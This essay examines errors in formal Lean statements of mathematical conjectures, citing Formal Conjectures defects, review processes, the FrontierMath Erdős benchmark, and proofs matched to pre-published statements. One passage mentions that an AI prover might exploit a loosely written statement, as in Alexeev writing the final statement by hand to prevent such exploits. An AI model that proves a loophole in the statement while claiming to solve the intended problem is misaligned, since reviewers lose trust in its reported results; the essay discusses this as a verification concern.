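  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0

-- only powers from the k-th upwards
∀ k ≠ 0, ∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1)⁻¹ →
  D.gcd id = 1 → ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d k
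```

The notation `∀ᶠ n in atTop` means "for all sufficiently large `n`". The two statements differ only in `k` and the condition on the greatest common divisor. A reader who didn't know the 1996 paper would have no reason to suspect that the first was wrong.

### Trivial answers to hard questions

Problem 728 also had a faulty source. It concerns whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. In the earlier Lean statement, the problem was to decide whether, for all positive $\varepsilon$ and $C$, some such numbers satisfy $a > \varepsilon n$, $b > \varepsilon n$ and $a + b > n + C \log n$. When $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, setting $a = b = n$ works for large $n$, because both products are then $n!\,n!$ and $2n$ exceeds $n + C \log n$.

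The revised statement considers only small values of $\varepsilon$ and adds an upper bound. For every positive $C$ and every larger $C'$, there must be numbers that meet the earlier conditions and also satisfy

$$a + b < n + C' \log n.$$

With the upper bound, setting $b = n$ would force $a$ to be smaller than $C'\log n$, but $a$ also has to be larger than $\varepsilon n$, which is impossible for large $n$. The restriction on $\varepsilon$ is also needed, because if $\varepsilon$ were 3/4, $a + b$ would exceed $1.5n$, which is above the upper bound for large $n$. A reviewer who knows Lean would also check `a + b - n`, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean returns 0 when the true difference is negative. The lower bound guarantees that $a + b$ is greater than $n$, so the subtraction gives the true difference.

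A commenter in the online discussion *To clear up a few misconceptions* concedes that only someone who knows Lean can be sure that such a statement is the intended one, but argues that checking it is easier than finding an error on an obscure line of a long proof. This is convincing for problem 728, whose statement is short and uses only factorials and logarithms, but less so when a statement relies on definitions that the reader can't see.

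One such statement was the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, an open problem that asks whether every smooth four-dimensional manifold that is homotopy equivalent to the 4-sphere (roughly, deformable into it if squashing is allowed) is the same smooth space as the sphere. Topologists normally take for granted that manifolds are Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A line with two origins looks like an ordinary line in every small piece, but it is not Hausdorff because any neighbourhood of one origin overlaps every neighbourhood of the other.

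Mathlib's definition of a manifold does not include the Hausdorff condition, so a formalizer has to add it as `T2Space`. Moalla and colleagues report that a statement about the 4-sphere in Formal Conjectures left it out. The statement was false because some non-Hausdorff smooth manifolds are homotopy equivalent to the 4-sphere but not homeomorphic to it, and h1 found a short disproof. Another contributor independently added the condition to the repository, along with a Lean counterexample to the old statement.

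Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements marked as open. It settled eight of them, two only after the team had repaired the statements. They list defects in at least ten statements, including that of the Poincaré conjecture. In Erdős problem 507, about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points, the formal version used signed area, which can be negative, and allowed repeated corners, which give an area of 0. In Green's problem 16, the formal version required a single number as the answer for every $N$, although the correct answer depends on $N$.

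### What a reviewer has to check

A reviewer has to read every definition behind a statement to understand it. Erdős problem 274 asks whether a group can be divided exactly into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes. The first Lean version applied a general definition of partition from the library to subgroups. For subgroups, this definition requires only that the parts together generate the whole group, not that every element belongs to one of them.

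In the integers modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} generate all six numbers but contain only four of them. The first Lean version still counted them as a partition into parts of different sizes, so the answer for this group was yes. The answer was no for the integers modulo 2, which have only one subgroup with more than one element. The statement required the same answer for every group, so no prover could have proved it with either answer. The repaired version defines an exact covering by the elements that the cosets contain, and the question is now whether any group has a covering of the required kind.

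Boundary cases deserve a separate check, because mathematicians rarely mention them. A finitely generated group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in $n$ steps from the identity is at most $Cn^d$ for some constants $C$ and $d$. An early definition in the repository was, without a type conversion:

```lean
def HasPolynomialGrowth (G : Type*) [Group G] : Prop :=
  ∃ S : Set G, S.Finite ∧ Subgroup.closure S = ⊤ ∧
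    ∃ (C : ℝ) (d : ℕ), C > 0 ∧
      ∀ n : ℕ, GrowthFunction S n ≤ C * n ^ d
```

At $n = 0$, the only reachable element is the identity, so the count is 1. The right-hand side is 0 unless $d$ is 0, in which case Lean evaluates $0^0$ as 1. The definition therefore forces $d = 0$, which limits the count to $C$ for every $n$. Every infinite group therefore fails the definition, including the integers, the standard example of polynomial growth. Replacing `∀ n : ℕ` with `∀ n > 0` fixes the definition.

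Trying to prove a small lemma, that the integers have polynomial growth, would have exposed this error. In at most $n$ steps of 1 or −1, one can reach the $2n+1$ integers from $-n$ to $n$, and $2n + 1 \leq 3n$ for every positive $n$. The proof works with the repaired definition but fails with the original. Formal Conjectures asks contributors to supply such lemmas with every new definition. The repository also places solved cases of a problem next to the open ones. For example, mathematicians know that Hadamard matrices, which are square matrices with entries ±1 and perpendicular rows, exist in size $4k$ for every positive $k$ up to 166, and $k = 167$ is the first open case. If a prover disproved one of the solved cases, the formal definition of a Hadamard matrix would almost certainly be wrong.

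None of these checks replaces the original source. Erdős problem 128 is to show that a graph on $n$ vertices contains a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least half of the vertices has more than $n^2/50$ edges. An induced subgraph keeps all the edges between its vertices. Erdős's 1993 paper has the word "induced", but the website had left it out, and the first Lean version followed the website. An ordinary subgraph may drop any or all of its edges, so no graph could meet the condition and the statement was vacuous.

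Formalization can also improve the original statement of a problem. Erdős problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the $(k-2)$th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed more conditions. One is that for every prime $p$, some value of $f$ is not divisible by $p^{k-2}$. If this failed for some $p$, every value would be divisible by $p^{k-2}$ and the answer would trivially be no. Bloom's website now includes the extra conditions.

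### Review at Formal Conjectures

Formal Conjectures combines these checks in a regular process. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Before the first release in May 2025, core Mathlib maintainers and other outside experts also audited the initial set of problems and the general setup. Contributors wrote the early statements entirely by hand, but most now use AI tools. Reviewers use language models to compare the Lean code with the source, and before accepting a submission, they run AlphaProof on it to catch errors.

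Of the repository's 7,559 statements, 2,144 are tests and 608 are API statements, basic facts that let others use the repository's definitions. Together they make up 36.4% of the total. The repository contains complete proofs of 98% of both kinds, so most of them do test the definitions. The open and solved research problems have had less testing of this kind. A successful proof is one of the best ways to find out whether a difficult statement is right, but only 1,234 of the 2,923 solved problems have a known formal proof.

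AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the repository, and people inspect the results. *Formal Conjectures* reports that these results mainly reveal misformalizations. This makes sense for open problems, because a machine is more likely to find a loophole in the wording than to solve a problem that specialists could not. The maintainers therefore inspect every claimed solution of an open problem by hand before accepting it.

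The process misses some misformalized statements. The audit, done after the repository's release, found at least 14 unfaithful statements in a sample of 100. Half of that sample was tests, interface facts and textbook exercises, which are usually simpler than research problems. Four of the 14 were impossible to prove as written, yet AlphaProof did not disprove any statement in ten runs at each of two search settings. Those runs were fairly small, and other provers may do better.

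Corrections also reach users slowly. The maintainers publish frozen versions of the benchmark to keep scores comparable, and they correct errors only in the next version. A developer who trains or tests a prover on an old version still uses the uncorrected statements.

### The 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had to vet a much smaller set. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that a model must prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom chose them as the hardest and most interesting problems left on his website.

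Adamczewski and Bloom took the statements of 50 conjectures from the Formal Conjectures repository. If the repository had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best, and if the problem was vague, he chose a precise question that kept its intent, usually the hardest. A model translated the other 18 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem. One famous problem didn't fit the prove-or-disprove format because its answer is a number, the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. That number is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark contains a separate conjecture for each value.

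Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges the limits of this vetting. The 18 new statements are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts, and errors may remain. On September 1, Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review the statements further. Bloom is as well qualified as anyone to judge whether a paraphrase of an Erdős problem is right. But errors like the one in `HasPolynomialGrowth` come from Lean's conventions, and knowing the mathematics does not help a reviewer who overlooks those conventions.

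The failed attempts offer some reassurance about the formal statements. In the benchmark run, five models attempted each conjecture with a budget of $300. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any. It solved two, and its other 66 attempts used up the budget without a result, except for one disproof that cost too much to count. In other, less systematic experiments, 172 attempts on 56 conjectures produced no solution. If any of those statements had an easy contradiction or a trivial counterexample, a model this strong would probably have found it. The failures are much weaker evidence against a change in meaning that left a statement as difficult as the original.

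Bloom also studied the solutions that GPT-6 Astra found. Problem 74 asks, roughly, whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though every finite part of it is close to being two-colourable. The model disproved this, and Bloom could explain its argument as ordinary mathematics. The argument removes edges in stages until two colours are enough, then puts them back while using a third colour sparingly. A solution that exploited a faulty definition would not contain such an argument, so reading the proof is a second check of the statement, but only for solved problems.

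On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 solved problems and mentioned no errors in the statements, but the page tracks solutions and does not report a new audit. If the 50 statements from Formal Conjectures were wrong as often as the 100 audited ones, about 7 would be unfaithful. The true number is probably lower, since Bloom examined the choice of statement himself and the problems are well known, but nobody has published a count.

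Even a faithful statement may capture only one reading of an ambiguous problem. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer system from Google DeepMind, resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements that Formal Conjectures contained at the time. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which the system clearly settled. The first part of problem 741 depends on the word "density", which has several precise meanings, and careful work in Lean could not have shown which one Erdős meant. The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open.

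### Statements fixed before the proof

Someone who writes both a proof and its formal statement can adjust the statement, deliberately or by accident, until the proof works. They have less room to do this if other people published the statement before the proof existed, as was the case for several results in 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take $n$ numbers to $n$ others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. Formal Conjectures already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof in the repository confirmed that it was false. The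 counterexample can also be checked without Lean, since anyone with a computer algebra program can calculate the determinant, and two points with the same image show that the map has no inverse.

The Navier–Stokes result depends much more on the formal statement. The equations describe how fluids move, and proving any one of four claims would solve the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem about them. Claims A and B are that smooth solutions always exist when no external force acts on the fluid. Claims C and D are that smooth solutions can fail to exist under a suitable force. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time under such a force, which would establish C and D. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's Lean file uses the repository's existing statement, changing only imports, attributes, the namespace and notation.

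A reviewer of this statement has to examine the definition of a solution especially carefully. The theorem claims that for some starting flow and force, no solution exists. If the formal definition is too strict, the claim becomes easier to prove, and if no flow at all could satisfy it, the claim becomes trivial. A simple test is whether a fluid at rest, with no force acting on it, satisfies the definition. The reviewer also has to check that the conditions on the starting flow and the force are not too loose, since loose conditions would admit flows or forces that the prize problem excludes.

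When the final theorem matches an expert-reviewed formal statement of the problem, the kernel has checked a proof of a claim that the claimant did not write to fit the proof. Critics can also check the statement's history to see who reviewed it, when, and what they corrected. A program should compare the theorem with the statement, including their definitions, as Comparator does for FrontierMath Erdős.

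A match does not show that the early statement was faithful. The four-dimensional Poincaré statement was also public before h1 disproved it, and the disproof matched it, but topologists learned nothing from it about the real conjecture. The Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results are more convincing only as far as people examined those statements better. A match also can't make a result broader than its statement. For example, a proof of C and D would leave open whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an external force.

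Many results have no published statement to match. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev let Aristotle formalize the proof but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI, according to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Writing the statement by hand gives a person control of the part that the kernel can't check. But that person already knows the argument, so it is still a good idea for someone else to read the statement.

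### Time, expertise and disagreement

There is little data on how long a review takes. For PutnamBench, a second person needed about 10 minutes to check a competition problem. At that speed, checking all 7,559 statements in Formal Conjectures once would take about 1,260 hours, and research problems surely take longer. Checking AlphaProof's 80 million training statements would take more than 13 million hours, or over 6,000 years of full-time work. *Formal Conjectures* does not report how long its reviewers take or how often they disagree. Alexeev's formalization of problem 367 took two to three hours, but that includes the proof.

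Expert review of a formal statement still takes little time compared with reviewing a formal proof line by line. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to an Erdős problem about unit distances. The written proof was 18 pages long, and its Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Nobody could realistically check all of that for errors, but a specialist can read the statement and its definitions. For a major result, a few days of expert time on the statement are easy to justify.

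Finding the specialist may be the harder part. Formal Conjectures has 4,689 statements in number theory and only 180 in algebraic geometry, partly because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that other fields need. In the thread about problem 124, Buzzard cited the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. Mathlib had a definition of elliptic curves but not of either quantity. Anyone formalizing such a conjecture must first write the missing definitions, so the reviewer has much more to check and fewer colleagues who could help.

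Qualified reviewers also disagree. The three people who graded translations for Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave the same translation very different scores, and the review by Li and colleagues overturned 22% of the "equivalent" labels it re-examined. That review focused mainly on doubtful pairs, so 22% isn't a typical rate of disagreement, but it shows that a single human label can't be assumed correct.

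A second reviewer helps most if they might notice errors the first would miss. Two people reviewed every problem in CombiBench, and Myers still found three with the wrong kind of distance. Besides the fault involving the word "induced", Erdős problem 128 had errors in its variables and in an inequality about the number of vertices, and the repository cites three further pull requests (proposed changes to the code) for those repairs. A topologist and a Lean expert who read the Poincaré statement together would have had a better chance of catching the missing condition than two topologists, who would both assume that every manifold is Hausdorff.

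Experts can review a random sample of a training set. If they find no errors in 100 statements, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 3%, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Reviewing 100 statements at 10 minutes each takes about 17 hours. However, the estimate does not include errors that all the reviewers overlook.
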